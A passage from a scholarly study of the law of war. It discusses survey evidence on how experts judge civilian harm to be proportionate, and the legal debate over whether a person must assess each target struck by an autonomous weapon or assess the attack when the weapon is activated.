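In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) put this question to experts. *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019), a Hebrew report on the same experiment, gives the scenarios and figures. The 1,483 participants were 289 academics from eleven countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and a representative sample of 960 Americans with no special expertise.

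Every participant read two scenarios from the same imaginary war. Country B has invaded country A to annex territory, and after two weeks of fighting A's army has the chance to strike from the air. In one scenario the target is the headquarters of B's general staff, which has considerable strategic value. In the other it is a fairly small air base, one of three, with only tactical value. Both are close to a densely populated area, and the chance will probably be gone tomorrow. The researchers stipulated that there was no less harmful way to gain the same advantage. Participants who accepted the target as legitimate then had four options: permit the attack only if no civilians would die, permit it almost regardless of how many would die, name the highest acceptable number of deaths, or say that they could not give a reasoned answer.

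The experts seemed to understand the rule. Academics and officers chose the two extreme answers less often than the lay participants did, and they accepted more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, as the rule implies they should. The lay participants made no significant distinction between the targets. But the experts who named a number disagreed widely. The table gives the median answer and, in brackets, the range of the middle half of the answers.

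| Group | Deaths accepted for the headquarters | Deaths accepted for the air base |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 (50 to 500) | 50 (15 to 100) |
| Officers | 50 (30 to 200) | 50 (20 to 100) |
| Lay participants | 47.5 (10 to 100) | 40 (12 to 100) |

The median academic accepted two and a half times as many deaths for the headquarters as the median officer, but the two medians for the air base were identical. Answers varied more within each group than between the groups. A few participants gave very large numbers, which raised the officers' mean for the headquarters to 11,448, although their median was 50. Neither an academic's discipline nor an officer's combat experience made much difference.

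Half of the officers who named a number would have stopped at 50 deaths or fewer for the headquarters, but a quarter would have accepted 200 or more. If the test is what a reasonable commander *could* decide, a reviewer who regards that quarter as reasonable must accept an attack that the attacker expects to kill 200 civilians, four times the median. Anyone writing a limit into software would have to choose among the same answers.

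The researchers also tested whether irrelevant details swayed participants' judgments. They varied the order of the two targets, told some participants that the attack had already happened, and gave some an estimate of thirty deaths. At least one of these details affected the academics and the lay participants, but the researchers found no such effect on the officers.

The experiment is limited as evidence about real commanders. Participants had only a page of text, with no staff, intelligence file or campaign plan, and only 66 academics and 99 officers gave a number for the headquarters. Mordechai Kremnitzer, an Israeli law professor whose reply appears in the Hebrew report, attributes the disagreement partly to different estimates of the military advantage. He also blames the vagueness of the rule and conflicting moral intuitions about killing bystanders. In the notation above, participants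 may have disagreed about *a* as well as *k*, and the experiment cannot separate the two. Real commanders would know more about what the strike would achieve, so they might disagree less. Better briefings probably would not remove the disagreement altogether, since even for the modest air base the middle half of the officers' answers ran from 20 to 100.

*In Bello Proportionality*, a 2022 philosophical article by three of the experimenters, argues that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. It suggests using virtue ethics, which starts from the character of a good agent rather than from a rule or a calculation of consequences. This would change what instructors teach officers, but reviewers would still have no number to apply.

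### Nationality, politics and culture

Americans disagreed among themselves more than the other respondents did. For the headquarters, the middle half of the American officers' answers spanned 950 deaths, compared with 83 for the Israeli officers. Among academics, it spanned 935 for Americans and 115 for everyone else. The Americans also tended to accept more deaths. Statman and colleagues think the two findings are connected, because people become less sensitive to differences between numbers as the numbers grow, so the answers of a group that gives larger numbers will vary more.

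They also divided the width of each group's middle range by its median, and proposed a ratio of 1 as the practical upper limit. Every group of experts exceeded it. The academics from outside the United States came closest, with a ratio of 1.15 for the headquarters, and the American officers were furthest from it, with 5.43 for the same target. So although shared nationality explains some of the variation, a court could not get a dependable figure even by asking officers from a single army.

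The Israel Democracy Institute highlighted the finding that, in their answers to a questionnaire, Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers did. This does not establish which army kills fewer civilians, because that also depends on each army's enemies, weapons, intelligence and orders.

Judgments about the use of force also vary with political views. In *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2016), Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon asked 331 lawyers and legal academics about targeted killings. The respondents' judgments responded to legally relevant facts but also correlated strongly with ideology. In *Moral Dilemmas in Military Situations* (2017), Kimhi and Kasher asked 357 Israeli soldiers, reservists and students how much force was acceptable to stop a "most wanted" terrorist, and examined how the answers related to religiosity, political attitudes, authoritarian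 personality and agreement with the proportionality principle.

Judgments also vary with the value people put on their own soldiers' safety. Lawyers disagree about whether this belongs on the military side of the comparison, and the ICRC's Quebec meeting devoted part of its programme to the question. Janina Dill, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino surveyed the American, British and Israeli public about trading risks to soldiers against civilian deaths. ELAC's *Janina Dill publishes article Inconstant Care* (2022) reports that answers depended on how nationalist people were and on whether they thought soldiers had consented to the risk, and that Israelis differed significantly from Americans and Britons. The respondents were ordinary citizens, so the survey cannot show what a reasonable commander would think, although commanders come from the same societies.

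Hasson and Slama (2023), in *IHL's Reasonable Military Commander Standard and Culture*, argue that culture already influences the standard, though nobody admits it. In their view, this has exposed the law to charges of Eurocentrism and neocolonialism, and states are less likely to follow a standard they consider biased. They explore a narrow cultural defence as a counterweight, but acknowledge that it could lead to relativism. That danger is serious, because a defence that varied with the attacker's culture would make a civilian's protection depend on who was attacking. It would also conflict with Nasu's call for courts to apply the law consistently, equally and objectively. The experiment supports Hasson and Slama's diagnosis, since American and Israeli officers gave such different answers under the same rule, but it gives no reason to accept that difference as an excuse.

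### The case for a wide range

Corn defends a reasonableness test that takes full account of the situation in which a commander decides. He objects to what he calls effects-based condemnation, in which critics infer a violation from civilian deaths and destruction. He accepts that the results of an attack are evidence, but thinks they can never settle whether it was lawful. Relying on them punishes a commander whose careful precautions fail, clears one who took none and was lucky, and rewards an enemy for placing weapons among civilians. One of his examples is an American attack on a bunker that killed over 200 Iraqi civilians. The attackers did not know that civilians were sheltering there, and Corn considers the decision to bomb it reasonable.

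Corn also suspects that years of counterinsurgency, with good intelligence and time to deliberate, have given observers false expectations about other kinds of war. In a large ground offensive, commanders set a broad aim and leave junior leaders to decide how to achieve it, often in moments and with no lawyer to ask. Like the Quebec experts, he would hold higher headquarters to a stricter test than junior leaders, partly because headquarters have more weapons to choose from. Gillard (2018) notes, however, that the rule itself is the same for hurried and planned attacks.

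Corn also worries that commanders who believe the law demands perfect results may decide that complying with it is not worth the time and effort. He therefore wants rules that fit military logic, and he thinks criticism of an attack has the most influence when commanders who take the law seriously find it credible.

All of this supports judging commanders by what they could know and do at the time, but it is a much weaker argument for letting them put widely different values on a life. Haste may explain why a lieutenant failed to notice a family in a cellar, though not why he should be free, once he has seen them, to count them for less than another lieutenant would. Corn's best answer is that nobody under fire can cleanly separate failing to notice civilians from valuing them less. He would have commanders in fast operations rely more on precautions and less on the proportionality rule.

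Corn does not think the standard is precise enough either. He argues that punishment for unlawful attacks will remain arbitrary until lawyers settle how much information an attacker needs. By analogy with American law on searches and seizures, he proposes a sliding scale in which the tactical situation determines how much information is required. In *Regulating Hostilities in Non-International Armed Conflicts* (2015), he had already called for a more meaningful understanding of reasonableness in combat, and presented it as a development of the law rather than a restatement of it. Other specialists consider the general idea of reasonableness sufficient.

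Some defenders of discretion go further. *Disproportionate Confusion About Proportionality*, a paper from the American advocacy institute JINSA, takes "excessive" to mean a much more significant imbalance than ordinary disproportion. It also says the rule prohibits an attack only if the attacker concludes that the harm will be excessive. Read literally, this is the purely subjective test that Corn rejects.

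### The case against it

Critics can point out that courts rarely enforce the limit. Amichai Cohen, another Israeli law professor who replied to the experiment, writes that no international criminal court has convicted anyone for excessive harm alone. In the few convictions for disproportionate attacks, the attackers had also failed to take precautions. Statman and colleagues found that experts agree only at the extremes, when the expected harm is tiny or enormous compared with the advantage. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Statman conclude that courts should convict for disproportionate attacks only in rare cases. This is fair to defendants, but most attacks fall between the two extremes, where the rule gives civilians little enforceable protection.

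Cohen replies to critics that the law left "excessive" vague on purpose, and that proportionality protects civilians mainly by making armies take care. Besides the familiar duties to gather information, reduce harm and warn civilians, he says the decision should go to whoever has the widest knowledge of the likely effects, as far as time allows, and the army must investigate when civilians die. A court can check whether an army met each of these duties without knowing the value of *k*. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Statman similarly look to the duty to cause no more harm than necessary to protect civilians, although they want research on whether armies observe it.

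The reply is strong when the attacker had a better option. In Kunduz, for example, it shifts attention from the value of the tankers to the pilots' offer. But it does not help when the attacker has taken every precaution and still expects eighty people to die. Only the ban on excessive harm can then rule out the attack. The participants faced this situation because the scenarios excluded any less harmful alternative. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Statman suggest that states might hold back in doubtful cases unless they face an existential threat. They admit that restraint also has a moral drawback, since it may leave a state's own civilians open to attack.

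The other objection is that a test based on what commanders find reasonable reflects the attackers' values. Bothe's criticism of the 2000 report was an early version of it. In its simplest form, the objection is that military people place little value on enemy civilians' lives. The experiment counts against that, because the typical officer accepted fewer civilian deaths for the headquarters than the typical academic did. But it does not answer the deeper objection that officers set the range of what counts as reasonable, their armies and countries shape their views, and the people who live beside the target have no say.

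Kremnitzer proposes a way to consider those people's interests without discarding military expertise. He would have the attacker ask how many of its own civilians it would accept as a justified loss if the enemy attacked for a similar advantage. He would also read the rule more strictly, so that an attack is lawful only if the realistic advantage significantly outweighs the harm to people who take no part in the fighting. This test is stricter than the treaty's word "excessive", and states would have to agree to it. Because there is little case law, he suggests mock trials covering different situations, and wants experienced commanders, prosecutors, public defenders and judges to advise policymakers.

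## The view that a person must assess each target

Some scholars, campaigners and states conclude that a person must assess the particular target before an autonomous weapon strikes it, and that no earlier decision can replace that assessment. They reason that someone who activates such a weapon may not know what it will hit. The officers and academics in Statman and colleagues' experiment all knew which building the bombs would hit, although they disagreed about how many deaths destroying a headquarters would justify.

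The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that nobody may let a machine initiate lethal force unless a human has determined, "in each and every case", that the force is morally and legally legitimate. Bangladesh took a similar position in the GGE in September 2026. Its delegate said that human control "should not end with defining a category of targets" and should extend to the specific targets, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session.

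### What selecting a target means

Suppose an officer wants to stop rocket fire from a valley. She can order a strike on one launcher that a drone has found beside a farm. She can send several munitions against a battery of launchers that the drone is following along a road, without deciding which munition will hit which launcher. Or she can activate a weapon that searches the valley for six hours and strikes whatever matches its profile of a launcher. In the first two cases she chooses objects that the drone has already found, while in the third she chooses only a class of object and the weapon selects targets from whatever members of that class turn up.

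States argued in Geneva about groups such as the battery. The GGE's draft description of autonomous weapons excluded a weapon if the people behind the attack determine the specific target or group of targets. Bangladesh, Panama and Colombia wanted "group of specific targets", which Bangladesh thought would make clear that a human had determined each one. Mexico proposed dropping "group of". The chair preferred "specific group of targets". He said the other order would treat every component as an individual target, so the word "group" would add nothing.

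A second United Nations transcript shows that the chair stated the meaning of "specific group" before the GGE adopted its report. It is a group that the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. A class of objects does not qualify if the system determines which of them to engage, so a weapon that works this way remains within the description.

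On this reading, an officer who sends munitions against the battery has determined the target even if she never examined the third vehicle. Bangladesh wanted a stricter requirement, and the difference could matter if an ambulance had joined the vehicles on the road. The chair's statement gives the each-target view some support, because it does not count choosing a class as choosing a target. But the statement only settles which weapons the description covers, not which assessments the law requires.

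Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, thinks that saying a weapon "selects" its target hides how much people still do. People choose the class of targets, build the target profile and set how certain a match must be. The weapon then only picks one object from that class.

His example is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that flies to an assigned area and circles there, searching for radar emissions. It compares each emission with a stored library of hostile air-defence signatures and dives at the radar if they match, without further human confirmation. If the radar stops emitting before impact, the Harpy aborts the attack. Unlike a guided missile fired at a radar that an operator has already picked out, the Harpy can attack a radar that its operators did not know about when they launched it.

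### Why an earlier decision may not be enough

Article 57 requires attackers to verify "the objectives to be attacked". Sari argues that this phrase means particular people and objects. An attacker can know that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the shape on a sensor is a launcher or a lorry. Drafts of the rule going back to 1958 used similar wording, and Norway's military manual refers to locating "the right person".

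Courts have also examined particular targets. In *Strugar*, which concerned the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik, the Yugoslavia tribunal did not accept a bare assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. It looked for credible intelligence to support treating the specific target as military and found none. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, who succeeded Galić as commander around Sarajevo, the appeals chamber refused to judge attacks by the character of the zones where they took place.

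Sari divides verification into four tasks. The attacker gathers information, checks how reliable it is, decides which legal category the person or object belongs to, and confirms that the weapon will strike that person or object. An officer who activates a searching weapon can do much of this beforehand for a class of targets such as launchers, but she cannot confirm the identity of a launcher that nobody has found. Sari therefore concludes that attackers cannot complete verification when they activate such a weapon.

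A target's legal status can also change. A soldier who was firing a minute ago may now be lying wounded or surrendering, and Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacking anyone whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise, as being in that position. A civilian who took part in an ambush may have stopped participating and regained protection. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to purely civilian use before the strike. Ireland told the GGE that an operator's assessment degrades as a system operates over more time and space.

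Proportionality is a further difficulty, because the officer has no value for *h*, the expected civilian deaths, or *a*, the military advantage, while the launcher is undiscovered. The value of *h* depends on who is near the launcher, and *a* depends on what it is doing for the enemy. Destroying a loaded launcher brings more advantage than destroying an empty one, though both match the same profile. Sari accepts this point too. He thinks the proportionality rule applies only once there is an actual target, which for a searching weapon is after activation. Daniele Amoroso, whom Sari cites, thinks proportionality can be settled in advance only for planned missions with weapons that do not loiter.

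Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the campaign Stop Killer Robots, draws a broader conclusion from the same difficulty. It argues that protecting civilians takes legal and ethical judgment "on a case-by-case basis", because combat is complex and unpredictable. It has made a related argument about policing. According to Common Dreams, the organisation warns in its report on autonomous weapons and human rights that nobody could program or train such systems for every situation at a public assembly.

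### Why it would have to be a person

The argument so far shows only that someone or something must assess the particular target after activation. Sari accepts this but denies that the assessor must be a person. Those who think a person must assess each target therefore need another premise, which they defend on several grounds.

Richard Moyes, of the British campaign group Article 36, takes the treaty's phrase "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to mean human beings, who must apply their own legal judgment to "that specific military objective at that time". He argues that building the capacity for judgment into a machine would abrogate human agency under the law. Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti argue that the law obliges attackers to exercise discretion, which automated systems cannot do. Human Rights Watch also makes the moral argument that machines have no compassion and cannot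 appreciate the value of a life, so weapons acting on algorithms treat the people they target as objects.

Better machines could remove one of these objections, that machines assess proportionality badly, though even Sari thinks current AI is not sophisticated enough for the task. The argument from dignity would still apply however much the technology improved, but its proponents must explain why a person's involvement makes enough difference, since someone approving a strike from a blurred infrared picture may feel no compassion either. The arguments of Moyes and of Lieblich and Benvenisti hold only if the treaty reserves these assessments for people, which Sari denies.

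Sari also argues that if attackers must verify the particular target, and only a person may do so, then nobody could lawfully use a weapon that selects its own targets. Lieblich and Benvenisti accept this conclusion, but most states and the ICRC do not. Sari treats their rejection of it as a reason to give up the premise that only a person may verify a target. This is a fair point against anyone who holds that premise but wants to regulate some autonomous weapons rather than ban them all. It has less force against Lieblich and Benvenisti, since states can be wrong about what their own rules imply.

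Sari's alternative still requires a good deal of human involvement. In his view, if people can do part of the verification with more confidence than the machine, the duty to do everything feasible obliges them to take part, other things being equal. He makes an exception when their involvement would slow the attack so much that the military advantage almost disappears. In the valley, with a working video link and a launcher that will stay in place for ten minutes, an officer would often have to look at the target under either theory. The two theories differ when the link fails or the target is about to move.

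### Existing law and a new treaty

The campaigners claim less about existing law than these scholars do. In its statement describing case-by-case judgment, Human Rights Watch questioned whether autonomous weapons could comply with distinction and proportionality, but did not argue that either rule requires a person to approve each target. It relied mainly on the Martens Clause, a provision in several treaties that protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule covers a subject. It found a gap in the law on autonomous weapons and called for a treaty to fill it.

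This argument is hard to combine with Moyes's, because if Article 57 already required a person to assess each target, there would be a specific rule and less of a gap to fill. The clause may also support less than the view needs. Human Rights Watch reads it as obliging states to consider moral implications when they assess new technology, which they could do without having a person assess every target. The organisation cited statements by states, AI researchers and religious leaders as evidence of public conscience. Support for negotiations has grown since then. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the ICRC cited a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument, but this does not show that those states agree on this rule.

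The proposals for a treaty are clearer. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (January 2026), Human Rights Watch objected that the draft's prohibitions largely repeated existing law. It asked for bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on systems that inherently lack "meaningful human control". Campaigners use this phrase to mean control beyond a nominal human role, but states have not agreed on what it includes. Human Rights Watch would also accept "context-appropriate human judgment and control", provided the text prohibits systems without it. It is warier of letting the context determine how much control is enough, and argued in a 2025 statement that the level of human judgment and control should instead determine whether a context is suitable for such a weapon.

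In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), Stop Killer Robots likewise calls for a ban on weapons that target people, and warns that a growing focus on legal compliance may lead states to play down the broader importance of human control. In March 2026 it asked states to delete a phrase describing one set of measures as additional to their legal obligations, because it wanted those measures to become the basis for legal rules.

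None of these proposals expressly requires a person to assess each target. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) records that in September 2026 the organisation urged states to keep a paragraph calling for a responsible chain of command and for limits on the type of target, the time, the area and the number of engagements. A cap on engagements suggests that a weapon may carry out more than one without a separate human assessment of each. Two months later Human Rights Watch (2026), with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, called for a protocol that would prohibit certain autonomous weapons and regulate others. Some of the scholars and states such as Bangladesh therefore hold the strict view more clearly than the best-known campaigns do.

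The Geneva conference of November 2026 did not add any of these rules to the law, though Anews reports that the expert group may recommend whether the instrument it develops should be binding.

### Ship guns and missile defence

For decades, navies have used weapons that strike without a person approving each target. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects ships, entered service with the US Navy in 1980, and more than twenty other states later adopted it. According to Sari, during an engagement it searches for airborne threats, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and checks the result without input from an operator. Defensive violence also counts as an attack under IHL. If the law already required a person to assess each target, navies would seem to have been breaking it for more than forty years.

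One response is to deny that Phalanx selects targets. In 2018 the United Kingdom argued that such systems detect targets from parameters that a controller sets, but do not select them by their own reasoning. That argument is hard to reconcile with the chair's statement of September 2026. A crew that switches on Phalanx against anti-ship missiles has usually chosen a class of target, not a missile or formation it has identified. During the September session Czechia asked the GGE to avoid wording that would automatically cover air and missile defence or active protection systems that guard vehicles against incoming fire.

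Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* concedes that some autonomous weapons have existed for years, but notes that armed forces have limited the types used, how long they operate, and the areas and environments they operate in. It argues that newer technology threatens to remove those limits. This distinction explains why an organisation might tolerate Phalanx and oppose a weapon that searches for fighters in a town, but it does not by itself explain how an absolute rule could permit Phalanx.

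A better reply is that the need for a last-minute assessment depends on what the gun shoots at. An incoming missile cannot surrender, be wounded or go back to civilian use. Far out at sea there may be no civilians nearby, so there is little civilian harm to weigh. The ICRC similarly distinguishes people from objects that are military objectives by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. It wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons aimed at people. When the target is a missile, the people who build the target profile and the crew who switch the gun on can settle in advance almost everything a last-minute assessment would cover.

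The reply is persuasive, but it changes the rule. Article 57 does not exempt missiles from verification, so either gun crews have been violating the article or assessing the class is sometimes enough. Supporters of the each-target view can answer that nobody could feasibly inspect a missile seconds from impact. But then they rely on feasibility, as Sari does, and can no longer claim that the law requires a person to assess every target. The more defensible claim is that a person must assess the particular target whenever its lawfulness depends on facts that nobody can establish for the whole class.

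On that version, whether a target needs a human assessment does not depend simply on whether it is a person or an object. The Harpy attacks radars, which cannot surrender, and recognises them by the hostile emission that defines the class. But an enemy can park a radar beside a school, and a match with the signature library would identify the radar without showing whether children were nearby. Vehicles can be harder to assess than radars. Sari imagines a weapon modelled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided munition with automatic target recognition, searching an area for several types of vehicle. It would classify them by learned features that stand in for the legally relevant ones. Both the status of the vehicle and the danger to people nearby could then depend on details that the profile leaves out. A ban on weapons aimed at people would not remove these problems with radars and vehicles.

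### Artillery and targets no one can see

Artillery is a hard case for the view that a person must assess each target. Gun crews often fire at coordinates several kilometres away and never see the people or objects there. If the law required somebody to watch the target until the last moment, it would forbid much ordinary shelling.

The usual answer is that a shell does not select anything. Sari treats munitions that fly to fixed coordinates as unable to select targets, because people identified and approved the target before firing. Those people may have relied on a map, a drone picture or an observer's report, but they assessed that position. The evidence can be poor, as it was at Kunduz, but Colonel Klein was still judging a particular crowd at a particular place.

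Anyone who gives this answer gives up part of the argument from changing circumstances. A shell takes time to arrive, and a long-range missile takes longer. In that time, a soldier may surrender or a family may walk into the target area. If a person's assessment can remain good enough during the flight, the possibility of change alone does not rule out an earlier decision. That depends on how much can change and whether anyone can still intervene. One delegation made a related argument in the GGE when the chair proposed adding "the moment of engagement" to the exclusion for targets that people have determined. According to a United Nations transcript, it objected that the essential question was who determines the target, not the precise moment when that determination takes effect.

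Supporters of the each-target view also have a reason to demand more from the user of a weapon that recognises people with a camera than from a gun crew. The duty to spare people who have surrendered covers anyone the attacker should recognise as having surrendered. A gun crew cannot see raised hands from ten kilometres away, but the weapon with the camera is close enough that somebody watching its picture might see them.

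The hardest comparison is with shelling a wood where a commander believes an enemy company is hiding. Nobody has identified an individual soldier, and the shells may hit anyone who is there, but the commander has evidence that this company is in this wood, and a reviewer could check how good it was. The officer who activates a searching weapon over the valley may have no evidence of any particular launcher. But suppose she has watched the valley all morning, has strong evidence that no civilians are there, and limits the weapon to ten minutes. She still does not know which launcher it will strike, yet she may know more about the likely consequences than the commander does.

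## The view that a person must assess the attack at launch

Some lawyers and governments think that a person must assess the attack when activating the weapon, and that the assessment must cover whatever the weapon may do afterwards. They think the law requires the kind of knowledge held by the officer who has watched the valley all morning. She does not know which launcher her weapon will strike, but she knows a good deal about what will happen if it strikes any launcher there.

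The ICRC makes the fullest case for this view in a position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: Selected Issues* (December 2025), which updates a text it first published that October. Earlier supporters asked less of the person who activates the weapon.

### From activation to limits

The ICRC argues that people must determine whether the attacks they plan, decide upon or execute are lawful. States and armed groups are abstract entities, so they can meet their obligations only through people, and the treaty expressly addresses some of the precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Machines may do technical work, such as measuring a radar signal, but a person must decide whether an object is a military objective and whether the machine's work is good enough to rely on. The ICRC adds that the legal definitions of combatants and military objectives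 involve values, and that no formula can fully capture them.

Once an autonomous weapon is active, however, no person takes part in selecting its targets. If only people can make the legal findings, they have to make them by the moment of activation. (The ICRC accordingly holds that an attack on each target begins at activation, which other lawyers dispute.)

The user has no single known target, so she must assess what the ICRC calls "any and all possible strikes" by the weapon. This includes strikes triggered by anyone or anything, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active. She must also account for "all reasonably foreseeable and relevant changes in circumstances" between activation and strike.

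Each possible strike has to pass the test on its own. In the earlier notation, the expected deaths *h* must not exceed *k* × *a* for any launcher the weapon might find. Suppose a launcher could stand in twenty places in the valley, nineteen of them in open fields and one beside a school. The officer fails the test if a strike beside the school would kill too many children for the value of one launcher, even if the mission as a whole looks acceptable. She has to keep the weapon away from that part of the valley or wait until the school is empty. She usually cannot justify that strike by what the other strikes will achieve. The ICRC would let her judge a strike's value in light of a larger attack only if the strikes belong together, as when several munitions target the radars of one air-defence system.

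The number of possible strikes grows with the area the weapon covers, how long it runs and how broad its target profile is. Little can change during ten minutes in a valley the user has just searched, but over six hours a crew may surrender or a school bus may stop beside a launcher. The ICRC concludes that a user can make the assessment only if strict limits on these variables keep the number of possible outcomes small.

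The same reasoning rules out some weapons altogether. The ICRC compares using a weapon whose effects the user cannot understand, predict and explain to blind firing. It expects this to exclude weapons that change how they function after activation through machine learning, and probably some swarms. An officer using a predictable weapon can still launch an indiscriminate attack, for instance by setting it to strike troop carriers where she should expect civilian vehicles to trigger it. She therefore has to know what its sensors measure and how darkness, bad weather or enemy decoys affect them.

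A commander's duty to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack continues after activation, so the ICRC wants designers to let users monitor autonomous weapons and switch them off in time. An automatic cut-off does not by itself satisfy the duty to take precautions. The commander cannot excuse a failure to intervene by saying that the weapon acted too fast. If she could feasibly have used a slower weapon that let a person intervene to spare civilians, the law may have required her to choose it.

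### Existing law and proposed rules

The type of target matters because the officer's finding has to remain true until the strike. Tanks, radars and other objects that are military by nature change status little from hour to hour. A hill, a hotel where troops are staying or a bridge that the enemy is about to cross becomes a military objective only through its location, use or purpose, and may stop being one before the weapon strikes. Objects that are military by nature are also easier to recognise. The ICRC thinks a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon set for the signature of an enemy submarine, but it sees a high risk that a weapon set for utility trucks taken over by soldiers will strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

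People are the hardest targets to judge in advance. A civilian who steals weapons from a base takes a direct part in hostilities if he does it to help the enemy, but not for personal gain. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle may look much like one about to shoulder it. States also disagree about the white flag, which some read as surrender and others as a wish to talk. The ICRC finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not pose a significant risk of violations. It adds that using them on a large scale when they cannot recognise people who are wounded or surrendering could amount to a denial of quarter, the crime of fighting so as to leave no survivors.

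The ICRC asks for a new treaty to ban every such weapon, partly on ethical grounds, and does not claim that existing law already bans them all. Its other demands also combine readings of existing law with proposals for new rules.

| Subject | What the ICRC derives from existing law | What it wants a treaty to add |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable weapons | They are indiscriminate by nature, or using them is an indiscriminate attack | An express ban |
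| People as targets | Every person struck must be a lawful target at that moment, which a user can hardly ensure in advance | A ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people |
| Objects as targets | Whatever triggers a strike must be a military objective at that moment | Only objects that are military objectives by nature |
| Area, duration and number of strikes | Limits narrow enough for the user to judge every possible strike | Express limits on all three |
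| Civilians nearby | No possible strike may cause excessive expected harm | Use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present |
| Supervision | Everything feasible to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack | Supervision and timely deactivation as far as feasible, otherwise self-destruction or self-neutralisation |

The ICRC says all its recommendations are based on existing law, and it thinks a rigorous legal review of a new weapon should already produce many of these limits. It also acknowledges that states disagree about what existing law requires, which is one reason it wants a treaty.

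The proposed rule on civilians nearby is much stricter than the present law, because the proportionality rule allows some expected civilian harm. Proportionality is the hardest judgement to make in advance, and the officer would seldom have to make it if the weapon were confined to places without civilians or their property, though she would still have to decide how long the valley will stay empty.

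The ICRC proposes no specific limit on hours, square kilometres or strikes, but it cites treaties that set precise conditions for comparable weapons. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, for example, exempts munitions that carry fewer than ten submunitions, each able to detect and engage a single target object, if they also meet other requirements. The ICRC also draws on the history of landmines, which it regards as rudimentary autonomous weapons. States first restricted landmines in 1980 and tightened the restrictions in 1996, and a large majority of states banned anti-personnel mines in 1997.

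Current practice partly supports the proposals. According to the ICRC, except for mines, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator who can intervene. But the ICRC also says armed forces are widening the range of targets and the situations where they use these weapons, so this practice may not last.

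### Earlier versions of the view

Critics doubted that a machine could ever tell soldiers from civilians or weigh proportionality. Roorda replied in 2015 that no rule requires a weapon to do either. He argued that the law's tests apply to the effects of a human decision, and that the most important decision is the one after which people can no longer influence the violence.

Roorda lists five things that the person taking this decision needs to know about:

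- the situation at the time;
- how the weapon will function and what effects it will have;
- how the situation may change before those effects occur;
- how accurate the intelligence is;
- what the law and the operation's own rules require.

If this knowledge does not convince the commander that the expected effects will be lawful, the commander must cancel the attack or postpone it for further planning. Planners can name more specific targets, shrink the area, shorten the time between decision and effect, set up a perimeter or choose another weapon.

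On this approach, a weapon that recognizes targets poorly may be lawful in an empty desert, while one that recognizes them far better may be unlawful in a town. Roorda also noted the paradox that a commander may want to restrict a weapon more as it becomes more sophisticated, because its responses become harder to foresee. His test is milder than the ICRC's because it concerns the effects the commander expects rather than every possible strike.

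Two councils that advise the Dutch government, one on international affairs and one on international law, developed a similar idea in AIV's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015). The campaign group Article 36 wanted human control over individual attacks, but the councils preferred to look for control in the entire targeting process, which they called the "wider loop". In their view, an operator who presses a button when it lights up, with no other information, does not exercise meaningful control. Commanders cannot follow attacks on individual targets as closely when the weapon is autonomous, so the councils wanted them to determine in advance whether its actions would stay within the law. Commanders would need more detailed information for this than they need for other weapons.

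The Dutch government adopted the idea. It reasoned that people program the characteristics of the targets and decide whether to use the weapon, and so remain in the wider loop even if nobody can stop the attack afterwards. The GroenLinks party disagreed and, according to the government's record of the exchange, wanted people to be at least "on the loop", meaning that someone watches the weapon and can intervene.

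Dutch policy later became stricter. The two councils concluded in AIV's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021) that nobody can lawfully use fully autonomous weapons and that states must prohibit them. The foreign and defence ministers, Hoekstra and Ollongren (2022), agreed to work for a ban. For other autonomous weapons, they accepted five factors as a good basis for regulation: the type of target, the duration, the area, the circumstances and the interaction between operator and machine. In 2015 the councils had treated much the same factors as ways to reduce risk. The ministers declined to define meaningful human control, because a missile approaching over the open sea calls for different restrictions from a chaotic fight in a crowded area. They also did not want a ban to cover existing defences such as the Goalkeeper and Patriot systems.

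The ICRC had meanwhile worked with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute on what control would involve in practice. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) asked who must exercise control, when and how. They assign it to the people who plan, decide on and carry out the attack, although a chain of command may divide the work among many of them. They want designers and buyers of weapons to prepare for human control from the start, but they regard the point of use as critical and hold that earlier involvement cannot replace a judgement about the specific attack. This position is much narrower than the wider loop, since a carefully written target profile does not make up for an officer's lack of knowledge about the valley.

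The 2020 report proposes three kinds of control measure. Users can control the weapon by limiting its targets, area, running time and effects. They can control the environment with exclusion zones, barriers and warnings. They can also supervise the weapon, with the power to veto a strike or switch the weapon off. Most situations call for all three, but where one is weak the others have to be stronger. For instance, if the enemy can jam the radio link, supervision may fail, so the user needs a narrower target profile and a fail-safe. When many missiles approach a ship at once, a supervisor cannot keep up, and the safety of civilians depends mostly on the measures the crew took beforehand.

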